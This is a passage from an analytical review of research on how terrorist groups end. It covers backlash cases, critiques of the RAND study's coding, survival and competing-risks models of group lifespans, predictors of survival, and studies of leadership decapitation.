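This case is the best evidence for backlash, because the group was strong when its supporters turned on it, but revulsion alone was not enough to defeat it. Some of Anbar's sheikhs had already turned against al-Qaeda in late 2005, and it killed several of them within weeks and broke up their alliance. In 2006 the sheikhs had American troops nearby to protect them, as well as money and police jobs for their men. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro concluded in *Testing the Surge* (2012) that neither the American reinforcements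 alone nor the tribes' change of sides alone could explain the fall in Iraq's violence. RAND's study of terrorist groups uses al-Qaeda in Iraq as its example of military force.

The same group also faced a backlash in neighbouring Jordan. In November 2005 its suicide bombers killed about 60 people in three hotels in Amman, many of them at a wedding. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that the share of Jordanians with at least some confidence in Osama bin Laden fell from about 60 percent in 2005 to 24 percent in 2006. But few Jordanians were sheltering al-Qaeda fighters, so the polls don't show that this change in attitudes weakened the group.

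Killing Muslims also hurt al-Qaida as a whole. Byman's *Judging al-Qaida's record, Part II* lists these killings among the main causes of the group's decline, but it also lists the American-led campaign against al-Qaida, the loss of its haven and its weak base of support.

### Do groups that attack civilians lose?

Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, found that 28 groups from the American government's list of foreign terrorist organisations had achieved three of their 42 stated policy goals. Hezbollah achieved two by driving foreign peacekeepers and later Israeli troops out of parts of Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers achieved the third by winning territory that they later lost. Both groups had attacked military targets more often than civilian ones. The groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their goals, even when their demands were limited.

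Abrahms argues that people judge a group's aims by its actions. When a group blows up a bus, people conclude that it wants to destroy them, whatever its leaders say about borders or prisoners, and so see no point in making concessions.

His sample was small and tilted towards failure. A group that had won and disbanded before 2001 would not have been on the list.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) makes a fairer comparison, between rebels who used terrorism in civil wars from 1989 to 2004 and rebels who did not. She counted only systematic campaigns of indiscriminate attacks on civilians as terrorism. None of the groups that ran such campaigns won outright, and they were less likely than the other rebels to get a negotiated settlement. In RAND's *How Insurgencies End*, Connable and Libicki likewise found that broad terror campaigns were associated with defeat, while insurgents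 who attacked selectively and spared innocent civilians had a marked advantage.

Fortna also found that wars lasted longer when the rebels used terrorism, which is some evidence against the view that such groups destroy themselves. A group can ruin its chances of getting what it wants and still survive for years, because bombing markets takes few people and the anger it causes makes a settlement harder to reach. Abrahms and Fortna provide good evidence that attacking civilians hurts a group's cause, but much weaker evidence that it ends the group.

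### Failing groups and surviving ones

Indiscriminate violence may also be a symptom of failure. Rebels who are losing ground can't easily attack soldiers, so they attack easier targets. They may also hope to provoke the government or frighten wavering supporters into obedience. Connable and Libicki write that indiscriminate terror is often a sign of weakness but can equally be a sign of overconfidence.

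In most of the cases above, the atrocity probably sped up a decline that had other causes. ASALA had lost its base a year before Orly, the Islamic Group's leaders had already called for a ceasefire, and the Real IRA had formed in opposition to a settlement that most people supported. The GIA had been losing allies for more than a year before Bentalha. Anbar is the exception, because al-Qaeda's overconfidence there seems to have caused its decline.

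Other groups have committed atrocities and won. The FLN, which fought for Algeria's independence from France, killed about 300 Algerian villagers at Melouza in 1957 because it suspected them of backing a rival movement. Five years later it was governing the country. French torture and mass detention had given Algerians stronger reasons to hate the French than to hate the FLN. The United Nations blamed the Taliban and other insurgents for most civilian casualties in Afghanistan in the decade before the Taliban took Kabul in 2021.

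A group benefits from having no competitors. Dugan and colleagues suggest that ASALA would have lost support much more slowly if JCAG and its parent party had not existed. They point to the Tamil Tigers, who extorted money from Tamils abroad and killed their Tamil rivals, yet kept the support of much of the diaspora. People disgusted by the Tigers had no other strong Tamil organisation to turn to.

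They also argue that denunciations matter most when they come from the group's own community. Turkish condemnation of ASALA made no difference or even helped the group, while Armenian condemnation was crucial. A government can't produce that criticism itself, but it can try to avoid drowning it out.

In 2024 Cronin applied this thinking to Hamas, whose fighters had killed about 1,200 people in Israel the previous October. She argued that Israel could still win by helping Hamas defeat itself, according to The Jewish Independent's *A radical suggestion for destroying Hamas*. She said Israel should send massive aid to Gaza, share plans for rebuilding it and make clear that it distinguished Hamas fighters from everyone else there. In June 2024 Robert Pape, an American political scientist, used Palestinian polls to argue in *Hamas Is Winning* that Israel's campaign was making its enemy stronger.

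In September 2024 the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research found that 57 percent of people in Gaza thought the decision to launch the October 2023 attack had been incorrect, the first majority there for that view in its surveys. Hundreds of Gazans marched against Hamas in March 2025. Unlike the sheikhs of Anbar, they had no weapons and nobody to protect them, and Hamas stayed in power.

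## How the figures change when endings are classified differently

The appendix to the RAND study gives one cause for every group that ended. It lists the Weather Underground under policing, although the group fell apart with little help from the police. It lists ASALA as a victory, presumably because Armenia became independent. Jones and Libicki had no category for self-defeat, so they had to put groups that defeated themselves under other causes.

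Their percentages also depend on which groups they counted and what total they divided by. Military force accounts for a small share of endings in every recount below, but the finding that politics ended more groups than policing is much less certain.

### Adding the splintered groups

The published shares leave out the 136 groups that splintered. The table adds them back.

| How the group ended | Groups | Share without splintering (268) | Share of all that ended (404) |
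|---|---|---|---|
| Splintering | 136 | left out | 33.7 percent |
| Politics | 114 | 43 percent | 28.2 percent |
| Policing | 107 | 40 percent | 26.5 percent |
| Victory | 27 | 10 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Military force | 20 | 7 percent | 5.0 percent |

A footnote in the RAND study gives the share of groups that splintered as 28 percent, but 136 out of 404 is about 34 percent. Politics accounts for 28 percent of the same total, so the footnote may repeat that figure by mistake.

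Which total is right depends on the question. A government has good reason to leave out groups whose members carried on elsewhere if it wants to know what stops violence. It should include them if it wants to know what will probably happen to the group it is facing, because splintering is the most common ending on the list.

Whether to include splintered groups matters most for the religious ones, which were the study's main concern. Of the 45 religious groups that RAND counts as having ended, 26 splintered, policing ended 13, military force ended three, and three turned to politics. Policing accounts for 29 percent of these endings with the splintered groups included and 68 percent without them. The higher figure looks like strong support for using police against al-Qaida.

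### What "politics" contains

Of the 114 groups that ended through politics, 55 had fewer than 100 members and appear on the list for a single year. One was the Totally Anti-War Group, which carried out attacks in France in 2001 to protest the war in Afghanistan. RAND reports that it then returned to nonviolence.

For a group like that, there may be little evidence beyond a few press reports of attacks, which then stop. The members may have taken up peaceful protest, but they may also have lost interest, gone to prison for something else or chosen a new name. Nearly 80 of the 136 splintered groups also lasted only a year, and it is often hard to see why they were coded differently. The list includes two small left-wing groups, For a Revolutionary Perspective, active in Switzerland in 2001, and Revolutionary Perspective, active in Spain in 2000. The first is coded as ending through politics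 and the second as splintering.

If we leave out every group that splintered or lasted a single year, 186 remain. Policing then has a clear lead, accounting for 46 percent of endings, followed by politics at 31 percent, victory at 12 percent and military force at 10 percent. This isn't clearly a better count, because governments do have to deal with short-lived groups. But those groups provide very little evidence about whether negotiation works.

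Many of the larger groups in the politics category signed peace agreements, but the list counts some agreements several times. It has separate entries for the FMLN, two of the guerrilla organisations that formed it, and a protest movement allied with a third, and it records all four as ending through politics in 1991. It also has separate entries for a Guatemalan alliance and three of its member organisations, all recorded as ending through politics in 1996. These two peace processes therefore account for eight of the 114 cases.

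Other entries are hard to justify classifying as politics. The Tigray People's Liberation Front led the rebel coalition that captured Ethiopia's capital in 1991 and took over the government, which most people would call a victory. The Argentine Anti-Communist Alliance was a death squad with allies in the government. After the army seized power in 1976, many of its members went to work for the new regime, which killed far more people than the Alliance had.

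RAND also classifies Italy inconsistently, treating the repentance laws as a political ending in the text but listing the Red Brigades under policing in the appendix.

### One cause for each group

The study classifies each group's ending by the factor that mattered most in ending the group. That could mean the factor that did the most damage over the years or the one that came last, and these often differ.

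UNITA, for example, signed a ceasefire after the Angolan army had already defeated it. RAND lists this ending as politics, which is correct if we classify endings by their last step, but UNITA belongs under military force if we classify them by what did the most damage to the group.

Policing and military force can be just as hard to tell apart. Brazil's military dictatorship crushed several left-wing groups in the late 1960s and early 1970s, partly through special units that combined soldiers and police. The list has two of these groups under policing and two under military force. Moving the first two to military force, along with UNITA, would raise the number of military endings from 20 to 23, or from 7 to about 9 percent of the 268. The share would still be small, but reclassifying just three groups would increase it by more than a tenth.

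### ETA

ETA fought for an independent Basque state in northern Spain and south-western France. It formed in the late 1950s, under Franco's dictatorship, and killed more than 800 people, most of them after Spain had become a democracy. It was still active when Jones and Libicki's data ended in 2006, so they didn't have to classify its ending. Anyone updating their list would have to classify it, and at least two classifications are reasonable.

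There is a strong case for attributing ETA's end to policing. French police arrested its three top leaders together in 1992, and between 2008 and 2010 police arrested a series of suspected military chiefs, sometimes within months of each other. By then ETA could hardly run a campaign.

ETA had also lost much of its support. In July 1997 it kidnapped Miguel Ángel Blanco, a 29-year-old town councillor, and gave the government 48 hours to move ETA prisoners closer to home. When the government refused, ETA shot him. Millions of people demonstrated against the group, including many in the Basque Country. Cronin would probably classify some of ETA's decline as failure.

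The case for classifying ETA's end as political depends on what its allies did next. Spain's Supreme Court had banned Batasuna, the party closest to ETA, in 2003, and its leaders could not expect to return to elections while the violence continued. From 2009 they pressed the movement to commit itself to peaceful means. In May 2011 a new coalition that included many of them won about a quarter of the vote in Basque local elections. That October ETA announced that it had ended its violence for good. It gave up its weapons in 2017 and dissolved in May 2018, without any concession from Spain on independence.

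A researcher who follows the RAND rules would probably classify ETA's ending under politics, since ETA publicly gave up violence while it still had armed members, and the category does not require a deal. That would put ETA in the same category as the FMLN, which won a new police force and a purge of the army. A researcher who classified the ending by what had damaged ETA most would probably choose policing. But ETA lasted another 19 years after the arrests of 1992, so arrests alone don't explain why it stopped when it did.

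Even the date a group ended can be disputed. ETA killed its last victim in March 2010, stopped its campaign in 2011 and dissolved in 2018. Researchers whose data stopped in 2016 would count it as finished if they defined an ending as the end of violence, but as active if they defined it as the end of the organisation.

### Broader categories and another list

In *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016*, Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2020) listed 760 groups that carried out attacks in those years. They recorded how each group ended, if it had, and its goals, ideology, size and home country.

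Two of the three had earlier studied 586 groups from the RAND list. They avoided some of the hardest judgements by combining police and military defeats into one outcome, and entry into politics and victory into another. By their count, 36 percent of the groups were still active in 2007, 19 percent had lost to police or soldiers, 22 percent had splintered, and 23 percent had entered politics or won.

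The next table leaves out the active groups and merges the original RAND categories in the same way.

| How the group ended | RAND's 404 groups | Later analysis of RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| Police or military force | 31 percent | 30 percent |
| Splintering | 34 percent | 34 percent |
| Politics or victory | 35 percent | 36 percent |

The figures match closely because the second analysis took nearly all its classifications of endings from the first. It changed only two, both for Northern Irish loyalist groups that gave up violence in 2007, so the match doesn't show that the original judgements were right.

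Merging the policing and military force categories solves the Brazilian problem, since it no longer matters whether soldiers or police destroyed a group. It does not help classify ETA or UNITA, where the choice is between force and politics, and it makes it impossible to compare policing with military force.

The 760 groups are a better basis for an independent check because Hou and colleagues took them from a different record of attacks, the Global Terrorism Database. That database includes domestic attacks from 1970 onwards, whereas the RAND database covers them only from 1998. A group that attacked only targets in its own country is therefore more likely to appear. Researchers still have to decide how each group ended, and the longer list includes more obscure groups.

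### Which groups get onto a list

Researchers usually start from records of attacks, which don't always name a specific organisation. The "terrorist groups" in *Global Terrorism Database 1.1, 1970-1997*, an early release of the database, included specific organisations but also labels such as "rebels" and "student protesters". Researchers have to remove such labels before they can study endings, because a label like "rebels" doesn't identify a particular group whose end can be dated.

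Even when the groups are real, one that changes its name can be counted more than once. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's organisation in Iraq was called Tawhid and Jihad until 2004, when it joined al-Qaeda and took a new name. In 2006 it formed an alliance with some smaller groups under a third name. RAND lists all three as separate groups that were still active at the end of 2006. Al-Qaeda in Iraq is therefore not among the 20 groups counted as ended by military force, although it is the study's main example of military force.

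West Germany's Red Army Faction has two entries, first as the Baader-Meinhof Group, which ended in 1977, and then under its own name until 1992. Both entries list policing as the cause of the group's end, which is doubtful for its last generation. Chile's Manuel Rodríguez Patriotic Front also has two entries. It won in 1989, as Chile returned to democracy, and police defeated a smaller group with the same name in 1994.

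Groups that stop attacking without dissolving can also be misclassified. RAND lists Egypt's Islamic Group as active despite its 1999 ceasefire. By the study's own rule, the group's ending should have been classified as political.

Some researchers instead count a group as ended after a fixed period without attacks. Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer, in *On the Duration and Sustainability of Transnational Terrorist Organizations* (2010), looked at what led groups to go three years without one. A rule like this is easy to apply, but the result depends on what counts as an attack. ETA killed nobody between May 2003 and December 2006, when it bombed Madrid's airport, but it set off many bombs during that time, usually after a warning. A researcher who applied a three-year rule and counted only deadly attacks would have declared ETA finished in May 2006, seven months before the airport bombing.

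Phillips (2018), in *Terrorist Group Survival as a Measure of Effectiveness*, notes that some groups disappear after a single attack while others fight for decades. A simple tally of endings counts each as one group, so a few people who set off one bomb count as much as the Tamil Tigers. Researchers could require a minimum number of attacks or members, but any threshold would be arbitrary, and a high one would exclude many of the groups that police deal with most often.

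Lists of terrorist groups mostly leave out cells that never carry out an attack. If police arrest five people who are building their first bomb, the group may never enter a database of attacks, so the arrests don't count as a success for policing. A cell that quarrels and gives up before its first attack may also go unrecorded. Police work and groups' own quarrels and failures probably end more groups than any list shows, but there is no good way to tell how many more.

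Press coverage affects the lists too. START, the University of Maryland centre that runs the Global Terrorism Database, explains in its *History of the GTD* that researchers identified fewer attacks from the period after 1997 because they could no longer find some of the older media sources. A group that carried out two attacks in a remote province and got a few lines in a local newspaper could easily be missing from the record.

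RAND warns that small groups may be more likely to appear on its list if they operate in rich countries with plenty of journalists. This could affect the shares of endings attributed to policing and politics. Of the 96 groups that ended in high-income countries without splintering, 92 (96 percent) ended in one of those two ways, compared with 129 of 172 (75 percent) in the rest of the world. If the missing groups were mostly in poorer countries and ended in the same ways as the listed groups there, military force and victory would account for somewhat larger shares of a complete list.

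## How long groups last and what predicts their survival

Researchers should credit a government's method only with endings that would not have happened without it, so they need to know how often groups end in general.

*Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2012) tracked 586 groups from the RAND list between 1970 and 2007, of which 371 ended in that period. About 26 percent did not survive their first year, and those that survived it lasted about 13 years on average. A rough calculation from these figures gives a group that survives its first year about a 4 percent chance of ending in any later year. At that rate, about 19 of 100 such groups would end within five years even if a government's method against them had no effect, and officials could present those endings as successes.

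Even this comparison is imperfect, because governments were presumably already acting against most of the 586 groups, so the 4 percent describes groups under ordinary pressure. Nobody has good figures for groups that governments left alone.

### Hazard and censoring

The final lifespan of a group that is still active is unknown, a problem called censoring, so a simple average covers only groups that have ended. According to Phillips's review of survival research, the groups on the RAND list that had ended by 2006 had lasted seven years on average. That figure leaves out about 240 groups that were still active, including ETA, which was then nearly 50 years old.

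Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include groups that are still active because it looks at each year separately. It estimates the hazard, which is the probability that a group active at the start of a year ends during that year. A group that is still active after ten years provides ten years of data in which it did not end, even though nobody knows when it will.

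Gaibulloev and Sandler estimate the hazard with this formula:

$$h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \phi(s) + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the effect of the group's age, each $x$ is a feature of the group or its home country, such as its size, and each $\beta$ measures how much that feature matters. The first part of the formula turns any value of $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. If $z$ is −3, the hazard is about 5 percent. If some feature of the group raises $z$ to −2.3, the hazard is about 9 percent. The chance of surviving several years is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

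This treats all endings alike, although the things that help police destroy a group may not make it any likelier to sign a peace agreement. A competing-risks model estimates a separate $z$ for each kind of ending. With three kinds, the probability that a group ends in way $j$ in a given year is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1+e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

and the 1 in the denominator stands for the possibility that the group carries on.

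The model works poorly when different types of ending affect each other. If arrests push a group's leaders to give up violence, as they probably did with ETA, the data show a political ending, and the model can't account for the part policing played.

### Do 90 percent of groups die within a year?

The best-known statistic about the lifespans of terrorist groups comes from David Rapoport, an American political scientist. In a 1992 encyclopedia article, he wrote that "perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year", and that nearly half of the rest are gone by their tenth year. No global dataset of groups existed at the time, so this was an educated guess. Dozens of later works repeated it, and one turned it into "well over 90 percent". In the 2004 edition, Rapoport applied the figure only to left-wing groups, but few of the people quoting him noticed.

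*Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (Phillips 2017) checked that claim against eight datasets. The table lists them by the attack records their compilers used. ITERATE is a database of attacks involving more than one country.

| Source of the groups | Number of groups | Lasted a year or less |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, Jones and Libicki's list | 648 | 25 percent |
| RAND, with duplicate names removed | 586 | 26 percent |
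| RAND and the Global Terrorism Database | 633 | 28 percent |
| RAND, a random sample | 100 | 59 percent |
| ITERATE | 1,414 | 67 percent |
| Global Terrorism Database, to 2010 | 2,223 | 68 percent |
| Global Terrorism Database, to 2013 | 2,437 | 71 percent |
| Global Terrorism Database, to 2007 | about 2,000 | 74 percent |

None of the datasets comes close to 90 percent. Phillips offers their average, 52 percent, as a rough guide, but the datasets fall into two clusters and none is very near that figure. They also overlap heavily, since three use the Global Terrorism Database and the 586 groups come from Jones and Libicki's list. It seems safer to say the share is either about a quarter or about two-thirds, depending on how readily a researcher counts a name in a news report as a group.

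Phillips thinks the shorter lists probably miss some small, short-lived groups. The longer ones may count aliases and cells of larger organisations as separate groups, and the Global Terrorism Database includes drug cartels.

Rapoport was closer to the truth about left-wing groups, at least in relative terms. In all four datasets that record ideology, left-wing groups were more likely to fail in their first year than religious or ethnic groups. The gap is small on the RAND list, where 29 percent of left-wing groups and 27 percent of religious ones failed in that time.

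His claim about the tenth year is also fairly accurate. Of the groups that survived their first year, 62 percent on the RAND list and 58 percent in Phillips's own data did not reach their tenth. For the 586 groups, Phillips gives 35 percent, while Gaibulloev and Sandler themselves give 56 percent. The higher figure seems to be a censoring mistake. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that 68 percent of all their groups existed for ten years or less, but only 63 percent had ended, so they must have included young groups that were still active, some of which will have gone on to reach their tenth year.

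A group's typical lifespan depends a great deal on the dataset. The median is a year or less in five of the eight datasets and between one and ten years in the other three. Insurgencies last longer, and Connable and Libicki found a median of about ten years.

Groups on the RAND list that achieved victory lasted 12 years on average, compared with seven for those that ended in other ways. Phillips suggests that endurance may help groups win. That is possible, but winners would have lasted longer than average even if endurance didn't help them, because a group whose members are all imprisoned within a year has little time to win.

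### Why the risk falls with age

*Determinants of the duration and ending of terrorist and other non-state armed groups*, which covers more than 600 groups, reports that groups are most likely to fail at the beginning and become more stable over time. Gaibulloev and Sandler also found that the risk falls during a group's early years, but that it rises again later.

Some groups surely learn to survive, but the average risk of ending would fall over time even if none did, because weak groups tend to end first. Suppose 50 groups are weak and have a 50 percent chance of ending each year, while another 50 are strong and have a 5 percent chance. In the first year, 27 or 28 of the 100 will end. By the fifth year, nearly all the weak groups are gone, and only about 8 percent of the remaining groups will end that year, even though no group's own risk has changed.

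Statisticians try to separate the two explanations by allowing for unrecorded differences between groups. Gaibulloev and Sandler did this as a check, and their main results about size and ideology held. That makes those results more credible, but the method can't fully show how much of the decline comes from groups learning.

### What predicts each kind of ending

The two economists later reanalyzed the same 586 groups using a competing-risks model. The table gives their main results, with defeats by police and by soldiers counted together. "Fades" means the effect was no longer statistically significant when they replaced all variables that change from year to year, such as a country's income, with the previous year's values. They did this because a group's ending might itself affect the current values.

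| Feature | Defeat by force | Splintering | Politics or victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| More members | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely, but fades |
| Bases in more than one country | Less likely | Less likely, but fades | No clear effect |
| Religious ideology | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | Less likely |
| Wants territory | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less likely |
| Wants empire, revolution or a new regime | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less likely, but fades |
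| Home country is mountainous | Less likely | More likely, but fades | No clear effect |
| Home country is largely tropical | Less likely | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Several of these make intuitive sense, since a group with bases in two countries can move when one government cracks down, and mountains and jungles are good places to hide. The paper suggests that harsh conditions at high altitude may also set members against each other, but the altitude result did not hold up in the check.

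In a given year, a nationalist group was about three percentage points more likely than a religious one to enter politics or win, and a left-wing group about two points more likely. These differences are fairly large, given that the total chance of ending is only a few percent a year. But the estimate relies on very few cases, since only three religious groups in the sample entered politics and none won. Most of the religious groups had also formed since 1990, which gave them less time to reach a settlement.

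The table's results for group goals give some support to Jones and Libicki's claim that groups with narrow aims are more likely to settle, though the result for the broadest goals is one of those that weaken. Unlike Jones and Libicki's chart, this model accounts for how many groups had each kind of goal.

A group's chances of splintering or reaching a political ending fall while it is young and rise later. Its chance of being defeated by force hardly changes with age, so there is little evidence in this model that older groups are harder for police and soldiers to destroy than younger groups of similar size.

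Such results can depend heavily on the choice of model, as those for military spending do. In the earlier study, groups survived longer in countries that spent more on their armed forces. This could mean that heavy-handed armies create sympathy for rebels, or that governments facing stubborn rebels buy more weapons. When Gaibulloev and Sandler used the previous year's spending, the association disappeared. When they also left out the groups that had won or entered politics, higher spending was associated with more groups ending.

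### The size of the group

Group size has the most consistent link with survival. Phillips compared the global studies that considered both the groups and the countries they operated in. Larger groups lasted longer in six of the seven studies that included size. Democracy had no consistent effect on survival, although researchers often use it to explain why some countries suffer more terrorism than others.

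The competing-risks model puts the probability of defeat by force in a given year at 0.03 for a group of 10 members, 0.01 for a group of 100 and 0.002 for a group of 10,000. If these probabilities stayed the same for ten years and nothing else could end the group, the chance of defeat within the decade would be:

| Members | Chance of surviving each year | Chance of defeat within ten years |
|---|---|---|
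| 10 | 0.97 | 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 percent |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 10 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 1 − 0.998¹⁰ = 2 percent |

These figures would be lower if groups could also end in other ways, because a group that has already fallen apart can't be defeated. If the group of 10 also had a 3 percent chance of splintering each year, its chance of defeat within ten years would drop from 26 to 23 percent, even if the police were just as effective.

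Gaibulloev and Sandler conclude that governments should stop new groups from growing. This is sensible advice, but their figures overstate the evidence for it because the data record only each group's peak membership, rounded to 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. A group that might have grown to 1,000 members, but whose founders were arrested in its first year, is recorded as having 10. Size helps groups survive, but groups that last longer also have more time to grow, and the model cannot separate the two effects. Phillips also warns that size probably depends on many of the other factors in these studies.

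### Allies

Almost half of all terrorist groups have cooperated with another group at some point. In June 2014, ten members of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan attacked Karachi's airport after the Pakistani Taliban helped plan the attack and provided local support. An ally can save a group from having to recruit, train and find weapons by itself.

Cooperation is also risky, since an informant in one group may learn about the other. The Greek group 17 November avoided foreign groups and went 27 years without an arrest.

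On average, the benefits of alliances seem to outweigh the drawbacks. All three studies in Phillips's comparison that measured alliances found that groups with allies lasted longer. *Terrorist Group Cooperation and Longevity* (Phillips 2014) found that alliances helped most in capable and less democratic states, where groups have a harder time operating. The number of allies a group had mattered more than who they were. A 2015 study of the structure of global terrorist networks by Frederic Pearson and colleagues also found that groups that cooperated tended to last longer.

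Groups may prefer allies that look likely to last, in which case an alliance is partly a sign of existing strength. Phillips answers that many groups form alliances while they are young, before they have proved they can survive. This only partly answers the objection, because other militants can often recognise a promising young group long before it appears in a dataset.

### Rivals

Researchers disagree about how rivals affect a group's survival. In *Survival of the Fittest* (2014), Joseph Young and Laura Dugan found that groups facing more competitors in the same country were more likely to end. In *Enemies with Benefits?* (2015), Phillips found that groups in violent rivalries generally lasted longer, and never found that a rivalry made a group more likely to end.

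Young and Dugan counted the groups in a country, while Phillips looked for groups that attacked each other. Groups may compete for the same recruits and donations without any violence between them. An attack gives a group's members a new reason to stay, and frightened civilians may turn to the group for protection.

But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. Gaibulloev and Sandler also counted other groups in the country, and in some of their models, groups with more competitors survived longer. They suggest this is because the police have to spread their efforts more thinly. In their later work, this effect appeared only for groups founded since 1990. Young and Dugan used the Global Terrorism Database, which includes thousands of tiny groups, and competition may hurt those groups in particular.

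Phillips's result also applies only to rivals with different goals, such as left-wing guerrillas and right-wing militias in Colombia. He found no survival benefit when groups were fighting over the same cause. This fits the Armenian groups ASALA and JCAG, whose rivalry gave dissatisfied supporters another group to back. It is also consistent with the Tamil Tigers wiping out their Tamil rivals in the 1980s, although Phillips says it is very rare for one group to destroy another. Governments that encourage right-wing militias to fight left-wing rebels may therefore be helping both to survive.

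### Sponsors

Foreign sponsors help insurgents win, but their support can help or harm terrorist groups. In *A blessing or a curse?*, Carter distinguished groups that fell apart from groups that an enemy destroyed. Money and other resources from a sponsor helped groups hold together, but groups with a safe haven from their sponsor were more likely to be destroyed by the state they were attacking.

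Carter's explanation is that a haven gives the sponsor something to trade, because the host knows where the group's leaders live. The state they are attacking can threaten the host until it reveals their location or expels them. Syria sheltered the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, for years, but expelled him in October 1998 after Turkey threatened war. Turkish agents caught him in Kenya four months later. The PKK survived, so losing a haven can lead to the capture of a group's leader without ending the group.

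The evidence on sponsorship is patchy because sponsors usually hide what they do. When Gaibulloev and Sandler added state support to their competing-risks model, it seemed to help groups survive. But they had to take the information on support from a dataset that covered different groups and years, and they advised caution about the result. They also did not separate money from shelter, the distinction that matters in Carter's account.

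### Deadliness and the pace of attacks

A group that kills many people may attract recruits, but it may also provoke a harsher response. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's main models, groups with more casualties per attack ended sooner, but the effect was tiny. Ten more casualties per attack raised the yearly chance of ending by about 0.03 percentage points, and the effect disappeared when they used the previous year's figures. For most of the period, they also had data only on attacks with an international element, which leaves out much of the violence that groups commit against their own communities. These results only weakly support the idea that killing many people destroys groups through backlash.

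Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008 and found that the time between a group's attacks tends to shrink as it carries out more of them.

They explain this by comparing a group to a factory. Each cell needs a certain time to plan an attack, and experience does not shorten that time much. But attacks bring publicity, which attracts recruits, who form new cells that plan their own attacks at the same time. If one cell needs 120 days, four cells working separately will produce an attack every 30 days on average.

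Clauset and Gleditsch simulated 10,000 groups that grew this way. The delay before the next attack was inversely proportional to the number of attacks so far, however quickly the groups recruited. If a group waits 200 days between its first and second attacks, it will wait about 100 days after the second and 20 after the tenth. In the real data, religious groups sped up the most.

Their model leaves out desertions and all government action, including arrests, so it describes a young, growing group. It can't explain why ASALA's attacks declined after 1981. But it gives a plausible reason for governments to act early, since a group they fail to stop this year may attack much more often the next.

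Clauset and Gleditsch found that most attacks kill few people and a few kill a great many, and that this pattern stayed roughly the same as groups grew. The Real IRA, for example, was small and only months old when it bombed Omagh. On this account, a government that reduced a group from ten cells to two could expect about 80 percent fewer attacks, but each remaining attack would be as likely as before to kill dozens of people.

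## Whether the method used against a group causes its end

In the summary of RAND's study, Jones and Libicki write that "policing is likely to be the most effective strategy" against groups that will not give up violence, and they put "40 percent" in brackets after it. Among the groups that ended, that is the share ended by police. It isn't a success rate, because it leaves out the groups that police tried and failed to end.

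### What the 40 percent leaves out

Researchers can't calculate a method's success rate without knowing how many groups a government tried it on. Jones and Libicki did not record this, and nobody knows the real numbers. If police had gone after all 648 groups in the study, the 107 they ended would give them a success rate of 17 percent. If armies had gone after only 60 groups, the 20 they ended would give them a rate of 33 percent.

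Even with those numbers, a comparison could mislead because governments mostly use police against small groups and armies against large ones. Jones and Libicki's percentages do not adjust for how much harder large groups are to end.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. In it, police face 90 small groups and 10 large ones, while the army faces 10 small groups and 30 large ones.

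| | Small groups ended | Large groups ended | All groups ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 36 of 90 (40 percent) | 1 of 10 (10 percent) | 37 of 100 (37 percent) |
| Army | 5 of 10 (50 percent) | 6 of 30 (20 percent) | 11 of 40 (27.5 percent) |

The army has a higher success rate than police against both small and large groups. Police account for 37 of the 48 endings, or 77 percent. Their overall success rate is also higher, but only because nine-tenths of their opponents are small, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. If each had faced all 140 groups and kept the same success rates against small and large groups, police would have ended 44 and the army 58.

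The example doesn't show that armies are better. With other invented rates, police would do better in both comparisons and the total would look much the same, so a count like RAND's doesn't show which situation is real. Sorting real groups by size would help, but armies may still face the better-armed groups within each size.

Most governments also use several methods at once. Abrahms notes in the roundtable by Alterman and colleagues that Cronin found it hard to identify any campaign in which the state had not used repression. Researchers therefore have very few groups that did not face repression to compare with those that did.

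Good evaluations of counterterrorism are also scarce. Carson (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the War on Terror*, notes the shortage of quantitative work and cites a 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley, who found only seven evaluations that were at least moderately rigorous among some 20,000 publications.

### Hits and misses

Attempts to kill or capture leaders are promising for studying whether a method causes a group's end, because luck often decides whether they succeed. In 1916 a team working for the American army poisoned the breakfast coffee of Pancho Villa, a Mexican rebel. He drank at least half of it and became only slightly ill.

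Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), compared successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. If chance decides which attempts succeed, the campaigns in which the leader escaped show roughly what would have happened in the others if their leaders had escaped too. He found 118 attempts on top leaders in 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of those attempts succeeded.

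A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed the leader than in a year when it tried and failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, since the average campaign had a 9 percent chance of ending in a given year and a 5 percent chance of ending in a government victory.

Johnston checked whether the successes and failures happened in similar countries. They were alike in wealth, democracy, troop numbers, terrain and distance from the capital. The successes tended to be in more populous countries, but this difference could be due to chance.

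But none of those measures captures how well the government was doing at the time. Raids and sweeps removed the leader in 64 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for bombs. To raid a leader's house, a government has to know where he lives and be able to get there, which suggests it may already be winning. Johnston's estimates held up when he compared attempts of the same type, but some raids probably succeed because the government has good informants, who also help it win in other ways.

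His results on violence are less stable. In the simplest model, successful attempts had no clear effect on the number of attacks or deaths. A reduction appeared only after he adjusted for the type of attempt and the region.

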